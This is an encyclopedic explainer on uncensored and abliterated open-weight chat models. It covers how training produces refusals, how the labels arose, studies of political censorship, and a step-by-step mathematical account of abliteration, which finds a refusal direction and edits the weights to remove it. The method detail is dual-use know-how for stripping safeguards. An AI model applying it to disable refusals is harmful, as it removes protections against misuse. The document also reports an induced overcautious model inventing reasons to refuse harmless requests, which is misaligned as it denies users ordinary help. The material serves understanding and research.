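# Abliterated and uncensored open-weight language models: what the terms mean and how refusal is removed

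## Open weights, safety training and refusal

Abliterated and uncensored language models are altered copies of published chat models that refuse fewer requests than the originals. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies that turn such programs into assistants also train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or an attack. If a company publishes the model's learned numbers, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and change it. People make uncensored models by training a copy further on answers that contain no refusals, and abliterated models by editing the numbers directly to suppress refusal.

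Those learned numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them step by step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. Many people call such models open source, but "open-weight" is more exact because the developer usually withholds the training data and pipeline. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

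A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

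### What the weights compute

Before a model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, here a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The other part, a small network with the name multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector: each computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, if $h_{\ell-1}$ is what reaches layer $\ell$, then

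$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

A model's weights determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the layers produce for a particular text, so they change with the text.

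Individual numbers in the stream mostly do not match single ideas, such as weapons, and the same number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have had more success matching ideas to directions. A direction is a fixed vector $v$ of length one. To measure how far an activation $h$ points along it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For example, in a stream of only two numbers with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while (4, −3), which is just as long, scores 0. Researchers treat a direction as a representation of a concept if the score is high for texts that involve the concept and low for others, and if adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a paper on extracting such directions, lists harmfulness among its examples, along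 with sentiment and grammatical number.

The idea that models store concepts as directions is a hypothesis with known exceptions. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Abliteration relies on it, since the method starts from a direction along which requests the model refuses differ from those it answers. Barez and colleagues warn that even if a direction can steer a model towards or away from refusal, it may not be the only thing in the model that represents refusal.

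### Where in training refusal comes from

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions of the same sort. Later training stages turn it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these stages for a model family whose developers published the full training recipe. They are supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order.

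In supervised fine-tuning on instructions (instruction tuning), the developer trains the model on instructions paired with example answers, which makes those answers more probable. Some of the example answers can be refusals. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) describe a data mixture they used to train several open models. About a tenth of it by weight was harmful requests answered with refusals, and almost three quarters was ordinary instruction data. The rest was harmless requests with helpful answers. Many of these requests used the same sentence templates as the harmful ones, so that the model would not learn to refuse requests merely because they sound alarming.

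In preference training, the developer supplies a preferred answer and a rejected one for the same request, and training shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

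To teach refusal with pairs of answers, the developer makes a refusal the preferred answer in each pair. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of these refusals. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The engineers therefore instructed the model to decline and paired each refusal it wrote with the answer it had given without that instruction.

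When a developer publishes a model's intermediate versions, outsiders can measure what each training stage does. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models harmful requests from two benchmarks and used another model to judge whether each final answer was unsafe. Olmo 3 has an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which first writes out its reasoning.

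| Olmo 3 7B version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the drop happens during supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither finished model returned to 3.0%. So the later stages do not automatically add refusal, and here they slightly reduced it. The two branches differ in their data as well as in their reasoning, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning alone.

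Base models often produce text that doesn't answer the prompt, so the base model's 39% does not mean that it refused the other 61%. On one set of test prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues' judge could score fewer than half of the Olmo 3 base model's replies. They compared base and finished models in five families and generally found almost no refusal before instruction tuning and reliable refusal after it. The finished models also refused more harmless requests. On a test containing only harmless requests, Olmo 3 refused 3.0% as a base model, 10.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 52.5% at the end of training.

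Some recent base models are exceptions. The base version of Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of a multilingual set of harmful requests, against 19.8% for the base version of Meta's older Llama 3.1. It also refused 27.9% of the harmless requests, which suggests that it had already learned to refuse. A plausible reason is that pretraining text now contains many chatbot conversations, including refusals, though these figures are not enough to confirm that. On a separate test of toxic text, the Qwen base model did about as badly as the older ones. Elon Musk's company xAI, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reports that after ordinary post-training its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific data.

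### What a refusal looks like

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another model to classify the 3,200 replies. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the user had asked. Of these refusals, 70% explained that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Most refusals by the older models gave no reason, including 92% of GPT-4o's.

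A refusal of either sort can steer the user towards a safer task. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it supplied a substitute, such as general information in place of instructions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, also describes partial compliance, in which the model gives information too general to act on and never states that it is declining. Such replies make it harder to count refusals by searching for stock phrases, as do changes in how models word their refusals. In early 2024 more than 90% of refusals from the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues tested contained an apology, and by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%.

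### Where a service can refuse

Some refusals come from a safety filter rather than the model. Li and colleagues received only an error message in 2% of their cases because a filter had blocked the request.

A hosted service can stop a request at three points. Before the model processes the request, a separate program, often a smaller language model, can filter it. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter, Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts users' requests and models' replies into categories the operator has defined. If the request passes, the model itself may refuse because of how training changed its weights. If the model answers, an output filter can still withhold the answer or replace it with a warning.

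A model's refusal and a filter block can look much alike to the user, but they respond differently to follow-up messages. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, studied whether a follow-up request can turn a refusal into an answer. Jordan logged filter blocks separately, reasoning that nothing said later in the conversation can change them.

Of a provider's safeguards, only the model's own refusal is part of the published weights. The filters are separate programs that stay on the provider's servers unless the provider publishes them too. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the provider places before every conversation, is also separate, so whoever runs a downloaded model writes their own or leaves it out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns businesses that they may have to add safeguards themselves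 to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. Casper and colleagues see value in releasing filters alongside open weights, but add that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release.

### Jailbreaks and changes to the weights

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open models, but their success rate varies by model. When Neuwinger and colleagues put harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, the Swiss model Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.8% of them, while Qwen3.5-27B did so for fewer than 0.1%.

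A prompt changes the activations for one conversation but not the weights, so the model's refusal is intact in the next conversation. Even an ordinary exchange can temporarily shift refusal. Jordan asked Claude Opus 5 for mildly contentious opinions about real institutions. It gave them in 29.3% of trials when asked directly and in 65.8% after it had refused a larger version of the same request. Several other models were less likely to give such opinions after the earlier refusal.

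Someone who changes a model's weights does not depend on the wording of a prompt. They retrain or edit a copy of the model and save it, and the change persists in every later conversation and every copy of the saved file. A provider that discovers a jailbreak can retrain its hosted model or tighten a filter, but it cannot do either to a file on someone else's machine. Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its safeguards. But the altered model still runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor it and cut off access.

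Many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and release the modified version for ordinary users to download and run. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

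## What "censored", "uncensored" and "abliterated" mean

People who publish altered chat models usually put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the name, and they often call the original "censored". "Censored" and "uncensored" describe how a model behaves, or how its maker wants it to behave, while "abliterated" describes how someone changed it. An abliterated model is usually an attempt at an uncensored one, but a model can be uncensored without having been abliterated.

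### Definitions

A safety-tuned model is one that its developer has trained to refuse some requests. Most companies' chat models are safety-tuned, and people usually mean this kind of model when they say "censored". The definition depends on the developer's training, so a safety-tuned model may refuse rarely or often, and its refusals may or may not be sensible.

Small changes to the training data can greatly affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. When the safety replies opened with a stock refusal and then explained it, the trained model answered only 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" When Kim and Kim deleted the stock refusals and kept the explanations, it answered 71%.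 Both versions complied with 6% of harmful requests or fewer. A user who calls a model censored may therefore be objecting to its refusal of either harmful or harmless requests.

An uncensored fine-tune is a base or chat model trained further, on data without refusals or with compliant answers, so that it refuses less. An abliterated model is one with weights edited to suppress refusal, without ordinary retraining. The usual edit stops the layers from writing to the residual stream along the refusal direction, which separates refused requests from answered ones. Both definitions describe how and why a model was changed, and neither sets a maximum refusal rate.

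### Hartford's uncensored models

In a May 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*, the machine learning engineer Eric Hartford explained how he had made several chat models that refused less than the originals. He adapted a script that others had written to uncensor a model called Vicuna, but his post became the usual reference for uncensoring models.

Many open chat models of that time had learned to refuse because their developers trained base models on answers collected from ChatGPT, some of which were refusals. Hartford deleted as many refusals as he could find from one such dataset, along with answers he considered biased. He then trained the same base model on what remained, following the original developers' procedure as closely as he could. His models therefore learned from most of the same examples as the original chat models, but from far fewer refusals.

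Hartford was after more than compliance. By "alignment" he meant the values and limits that training gives a model, and he thought that the open models had inherited OpenAI's, including what he saw as a progressive political slant. He wanted a chat model without built-in alignment so that any group could add its own. His description of a 13-billion-parameter version, in Hugging Face's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, gives the same purpose and adds that he had cut out moralising answers too. (Hugging Face is the website where most developers publish open-weight models, each with a descriptive page, the model card.)

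His "uncensored" is therefore broader and vaguer than "trained without refusals". A commenter on the post pointed out that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but whoever decides which answers are biased may only be adding their own bias.

Hartford offered a more compliant model, not one that never refuses. In another of his model cards on Hugging Face, he wrote that nobody can make a "truly uncensored" model from LLaMA, the Meta base model he started from, because it has "inherent ethical beliefs". The same card warns that an uncensored model has no guardrails. The two statements are consistent only if "guardrails" means limits that a developer added on purpose.

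The word "uncensored" spread quickly. George Sung and Jarrad Hope used Hartford's process to make Llama 2 Uncensored, according to its page on Ollama, a service for running open-weight models on a user's own computer. In August 2023, Ollama's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* compared that model's answers with those of the "censored" Llama 2. It also listed other uncensored models, including one from the company Nous Research, which had trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on more than 300,000 instructions. Ollama credited that model with an "absence of OpenAI censorship mechanisms". Here "uncensored" describes a developer's own chat model, which was not made by altering a version that refused requests. The label also reached investors and the press. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* covered a grant from that venture capital firm to several open-source developers, including Hartford.

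### FailSpy's coinage

The term "abliterated" is about a year newer. A developer known as FailSpy published an edited version of Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model, which Featherless' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) dates to 7 May 2024. FailSpy followed a method from a research post on refusal that used the term "ablation" for removing a feature from a model.

FailSpy explained the new word "abliterated" in the card for a later version, which someone else reposted on Hugging Face as *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*. FailSpy coined it from "ablate" and "obliterated" to distinguish the model from "uncensored" fine-tunes. But in the same card FailSpy called the model "uncensored in the purest form I can manage", meaning that only the refusals had changed. So from the beginning "abliterated" referred to a method, and the people who used it still called the result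 uncensored. FailSpy also warned that the model may still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user about ethics.

In later comments on Hugging Face, FailSpy recalled that "abliterated" was intended only as a tag for FailSpy's own models and that other developers had been calling the technique "orthogonalization". When another user proposed "debridement", the surgical removal of dead tissue, FailSpy replied that it would have been a better name.

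FailSpy also described two ways to censor a language model. A developer can keep certain material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or let the model learn the material and then train it to withhold it. Abliteration can undo only the withholding. FailSpy gave the example of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model trained on carefully selected text. After a strong edit, the model no longer refused, but it couldn't produce the material either, whereas Llama could. This was one developer's impression, without published measurements, but the distinction between missing and withheld knowledge is sound.

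### Refusing harm and avoiding politics

People also call a model censored when it avoids political subjects, which is a different complaint. Researchers disagree about what the word covers.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use "censorship" narrowly, for content restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. By that definition, a developer that decides for itself to train a model not to explain how to make bombs has not censored it. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use the word for any deliberate restriction of a model's output, whoever decided on it, including the prevention of toxic or illegal content. They note that outsiders often can't establish intent, so in practice they also apply the word to omissions that nobody can show were deliberate.

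Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated the whole set in 100 separate conversations with each model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The 2.8% refusal rate was for Llama 2 Uncensored, the model made by Hartford's process, and was higher than the rates for the ordinary Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that uncensoring made the model refuse more, because Pan and Xu counted refusals by looking for set phrases in short replies. They also counted statements that the model was unable to answer, which a small model may produce for many reasons. More probably, the ordinary Llama 2 hardly refused these questions, so uncensoring had almost nothing to remove. Either way, the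 word "uncensored" in a model's name was not useful for predicting how it would handle Chinese politics.

The gap between the Chinese and American models could have causes other than regulation, and Pan and Xu checked two. If Chinese training text were responsible, the gap should mostly disappear when the questions are asked in English. The Chinese models refused less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of models. If Chinese developers had built more cautious or less capable models, the gap should be about as large on innocuous topics, but it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, also came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu stress that none of this proves that the rules caused the refusals.

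Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a sharper test on ten models by changing only the country each request concerned. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was a foreign or fictional one. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not produce either pattern. Because each model is compared with itself, the result doesn't depend on which Chinese and American models one picks. Liu and colleagues found that differences in overall refusal rates do depend on that choice, which is a reason to read Pan and Xu's totals as describing nine models rather than two countries.

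### Censorship without a refusal

A model can censor a political topic without refusing to discuss it. Noels and colleagues use "hard censorship" for explicit refusals and for irrelevant or placeholder replies. They use "soft censorship" for answers that leave out or play down something important, such as a description of Stalin that omits accusations of genocide.

They studied hard and soft censorship in 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They asked the models "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name, in the six official languages of the United Nations, and collected about 156,000 replies. About 3.3% of the replies were refusals. Providers' restrictions mostly affected their domestic audiences, and models tended to show either hard or soft censorship but rarely both.

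Noels and colleagues sorted the refusals by probable origin. Error messages and identical stock replies probably come from a filter around the model, and refusals whose wording varies probably come from the model's training.

Soft censorship is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of what a complete answer should contain. Noels and colleagues compared the models' answers with one another. If enough models mentioned, for example, a person's crime or contribution to human rights, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as soft censorship. This method could mistake a brief answer for a censored one, and it can't detect anything that all the models leave out. Researchers also disagree about how to treat false answers. Pan and Xu take a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship, and one of their examples is a Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo, the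 imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Noels and colleagues exclude such answers because they think a provider is unlikely to train a model to make things up.

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, shows why this matters for attempts to uncensor a model. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on these prompts. It gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government in 97.3% of cases and refused in the other 2.7%. These figures show how R1 censors, not how often, because the dataset includes only prompts that it censored. Editing R1 only to stop it from refusing might therefore leave most of these answers unchanged, unless the stock answers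 and the refusals depend on the same mechanism inside the model.

Naseh and colleagues call restrictions that R1 shares with other companies' models "global" censorship, and those peculiar to R1 "local" censorship. Global censorship covers subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, while local censorship mostly covers Chinese politics. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, because many asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. Without the distinction, a researcher using that set would have counted ordinary safety refusals as political censorship. The classification depends on the comparison models, so if every large developer avoided the same political subject, the avoidance would count as global.

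R1's political restrictions are in its weights, so they remain when someone downloads the model and runs it privately. Naseh and colleagues believe R1 was the first model for which this was true.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Some base models refuse requests even though they have had no separate safety training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. Neuwinger and colleagues found much less refusal in most of the base models they tested, and the choice of models and the wording of the prompts may both contribute to the difference. In the discussion of the paper, one reader reported refusals of every harmful request after introducing the text as a chat with a helpful assistant. A refusal is a plausible continuation of such a chat. Another reader pointed out that two of the models were not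 trained on unfiltered web text. A base model that sometimes refuses is neither safety-tuned nor uncensored, and its tendency to refuse may survive in an uncensored fine-tune made from it, as Hartford's remark about LLaMA suggests.

**Official models that rarely refuse.** Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without any jailbreak. On these requests it behaved as people expect an uncensored model to, but it is a safety-tuned model with a gap in its refusals, and nobody had altered it. The result is weak evidence of how often it refuses other kinds of requests.

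Developers also train some models to comply with everything. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes these "helpful-only" models and their use in measuring dangerous capabilities, where an ordinary model's refusals would interfere. Helpful-only models may behave much like uncensored fine-tunes, and the training can be similar. The main differences are who makes them and why.

**Models with several alterations.** Hugging Face's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), an article by Maxime Labonne, calls Meta's Llama 3 chat models "heavily censored" because they refuse requests seen as harmful, which is the safety sense of the word. Labonne started with a merge, a model made by combining the weights of several others, rather than one of Meta's own releases, and edited it to suppress refusal. Its benchmark scores fell, so he trained it further on preferred and rejected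 answers, which recovered most of the loss. The result was a merge, an abliterated model and a fine-tune at once. The model's name still included "abliterated", although this described only one of the changes and the later training could have made it refuse more or less often.

A merge can also lose refusals without anyone intending it, for instance if one of its parents is an uncensored fine-tune. Such a merge has not been abliterated, and "uncensored" at most describes its resulting behavior.

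Catalogues also mix the methods. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a Hugging Face comparison of "abliteration variants" of Google's Gemma 4 12B, includes one that its maker produced by further training, with an abliterated model as the teacher. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a similar Hugging Face comparison for a smaller Gemma model, groups complete fine-tunes with edited models. The label is also a poor guide to behaviour, since one of the 12B variants answered 45.8% of the harmful test requests and another answered 89.8%.

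**Models freed only from political censorship.** Naseh and colleagues also evaluated existing techniques for removing R1's political restrictions. Suppose one of them makes R1 discuss Taiwan and Tiananmen Square openly while it still refuses to help with a cyberattack. The model is no longer censored by Pan and Xu's definition, but it is still safety-tuned by the definitions used for safety refusals, so it will disappoint a user who downloads it hoping for fewer refusals in general. "Politically uncensored" would describe it more accurately than "uncensored".

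**Hosted "unrestricted" services.** On 31 August 2026, a startup called Abliteration announced a model for offensive cybersecurity and other work that mainstream models refuse, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026). The company said it had edited the weights of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to remove its refusals. The service still does not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Those limits could come from the edited model, a filter around it, or both, and a customer who sees only the replies can't easily tell which. The model can therefore be abliterated in the exact sense while the service blocks some requests.

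The table lists the main categories. Its third and fourth columns assume that each model is labelled accurately, which depends on the person who applied the label.

| Category | What someone changed, and how | What a reader can infer | What a reader can't infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing after the initial training on text | The developer has not yet trained it as an assistant | That it never refuses |
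| Safety-tuned model ("censored") | The developer trained it to refuse some requests | The developer wanted it to decline certain things | Which requests it refuses, how often, or whether it also avoids political topics |
| Uncensored fine-tune | Someone trained a base or chat model on data without refusals or with compliant answers | The maker wanted fewer refusals | How much it still refuses, or whether the maker also removed opinions and moralising |
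| Abliterated model | Someone edited the weights directly to suppress refusal | The edit targeted refusal rather than knowledge | How much it still refuses, what it knows, or whether anyone trained it afterwards |
| Abliterated and fine-tuned model | Someone edited the weights and also trained the model, in either order | More than one step shaped its refusals | Which step produced a given behaviour |
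| Politically uncensored model | Someone trained or edited it to answer on suppressed political topics | The maker wanted open answers on those topics | That it refuses fewer harmful requests, or that every slanted answer is gone |
| Hosted "unrestricted" service | The operator chose or altered a model and controls any filters around it | The operator advertises fewer refusals | What it still blocks, and whether the model or a filter does the blocking |

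## How abliteration removes refusal

Abliteration comes from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues suppressed refusal in 13 open chat models by removing one direction from the residual stream. They had described the method two months earlier in a preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which FailSpy followed.

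The team was originally looking for a refusal circuit, meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that together produce a refusal, and not for a way to uncensor models. They found only a rough outline of one and learned little from it, so they studied the contents of the residual stream instead. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same feature in the stream, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and adding it during a harmless request should cause one.

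### Finding the direction

To look for such a feature, the researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They usually took the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request and is about to begin its reply. At each layer they averaged the activations for each set, subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, and scaled the result to length one:

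$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Researchers call this the difference-in-means method. Suppose a stream has only two numbers. If harmful requests average (4, 4) and harmless ones average (1, 0), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The multiplication described earlier then gives the harmful average a score of 5.6 along $r$ and the harmless average a score of 0.6.

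Individual requests differ in many ways unrelated to refusal, such as length, wording and subject. Averaging mostly cancels the differences that occur about equally in both sets. Systematic differences between the sets remain, so $r$ can also reflect the topics or tone of the harmful requests.

In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests on the same topics yielded no direction that worked, although matching the topics might be expected to give a cleaner direction. One possible reason is that the usual direction works partly because it carries information about a request's topic, though a single negative result can't establish that.

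The averaging procedure gives one candidate direction per layer. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a separate set of harmful requests and kept the one that best suppressed refusal.

The preview also describes a check that doesn't use the two averages. The researchers pooled the harmful and harmless activations and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which they varied most. That direction alone separated the two sets, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means. The researchers took this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. It is better evidence that the difference between harmful and harmless requests is large and simple, because the technique uses no information about whether the model refused.

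### Removing the direction from an activation

To remove the direction, one measures how far an activation $x$ points along $r$ and subtracts exactly that much of $r$:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x).$$

If an activation $x$ is (5, 2), its component along $r$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68) leaves $x'$ = (2.24, −1.68). The new activation's component along $r$ is 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0.

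Removing the component along $r$ leaves everything at right angles to $r$ unchanged. In the example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to $r$, and the activation's component along it is 2.8 both before and after the removal. The example has only two dimensions, so removing one halves what the stream can represent, whereas a real stream loses one dimension out of several thousand.

Removing the component at only one layer might not be enough, because a later layer could add it back. Arditi and colleagues therefore removed it from whatever each part of the model added to the stream, at every layer and token. They used the same $r$ throughout, although it came from a single layer.

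### Making the change permanent

In that form, the method needs extra software that intervenes while the model runs. The weights don't change, and the refusals return when the software is switched off. Arditi and colleagues found that changing the weights instead gave the same result.

The last step of each attention part and each MLP is to multiply an internal vector $z$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and add the product $Wz$ to the stream. The edit replaces $W$ with

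$$W' = W - r\,(r^{\top} W).$$

Here $r^{\top}W$ is a row of numbers that gives, for each entry of $z$, how much that entry contributes along $r$. The edit subtracts those contributions in advance. Multiplying out shows that it does the same job as the intervention:

$$W'z = Wz - r\,(r \cdot Wz).$$

The right-hand side is the earlier formula with $Wz$ in place of $x$. The equation holds for every $z$, so nobody needs to know what text the model will process.

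The toy example can be extended to show this. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = (1, 2), \qquad Wz = (5, 2).$$

Then $r^{\top}W$ = (2.2, 1.2), and the edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} -0.32 & 1.28 \\ 0.24 & -0.96 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by the same $z$ gives (2.24, −1.68), as before. Both columns of $W'$ are multiples of (4, −3), which is perpendicular to $r$. For any $z$, the product is a combination of those columns, so the matrix can no longer produce any output along $r$.

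The two versions match exactly only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream. The preview lists the attention and MLP output matrices in all layers, the matrix that turns tokens into their starting vectors and, in models that have one, the matrix that encodes each token's position. If none of the contributions has a component along $r$, their sum has none either. The edited weights can be saved as an ordinary model file that runs on the same software and at the same speed as the original.

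Many later versions are less thorough. They edit only the attention and MLP output matrices, so the stream can still start with whatever component the token vectors bring. They may also remove only part of the direction. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, writes the edit with a strength factor $\alpha$:

$$W' = W - \alpha\, r\,(r^{\top} W).$$

Setting $\alpha$ = 1 gives the full edit. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the example activation's component along $r$ would fall from 4.6 to 2.3. The strength can differ from layer to layer.

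In some newer architectures, even the full edit does not completely remove the refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) explains that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 normalise each part's output before adding it to the stream. The normalisation divides the whole vector by its overall size, which preserves its direction, then multiplies each number by a separate learned factor, which can change its direction. In the toy example, factors of 1 and 2 would turn the edited output (2.24, −1.68) into (2.24, −3.36), which scores about −1.3 along $r$ instead of zero.

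Young adjusted one version of the edit for these factors and tested it on four such models. All four refused 3 to 20 percentage points less often than after the unadjusted edit, although two also lost a good deal of general ability. So a model can seem to resist abliteration because of how its layers connect, rather than because its developer trained refusal into it more deeply.

### The experiments on 13 models

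The 13 chat models came from several developers and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. To test removal, the researchers gave each model the same 100 harmful requests, with and without the intervention. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware, privacy and physical harm.

Each reply received two scores. The first counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The second recorded whether Meta's filter model, Llama Guard 2, classified the content as safe. The second score was needed because a model can drop its stock phrases and still not answer the request, for example by changing the subject or producing nonsense.

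Removing the direction suppressed refusal in all the models. In the preview, the researchers said this might not hold for later models, which would be larger and might be trained differently. When Young tested newer models under a limit on how much an edit could change ordinary replies, one version of the method left Gemma 4 31B refusing about as often as before.

To test the opposite intervention, the researchers used 128 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They first measured the average score $a$ of harmful requests along $r$, then gave each harmless activation that score:

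$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x) + a\,r.$$

In the toy example, $a$ is 5.6, so the harmless average (1, 0) becomes the harmful average (4, 4). The researchers made this change only at the layer the direction came from. One layer can be enough when adding the direction, because whatever is added to the stream stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

The models began to refuse harmless requests. When asked for five books about machine learning, Google's Gemma 7B replied that this would be "unethical and potentially harmful" because people can use machine learning for malicious purposes. When asked why gamification matters in education, it objected that games can be addictive. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common the effect was. They do show that the model made up reasons to fit each request instead of only repeating a stock phrase.

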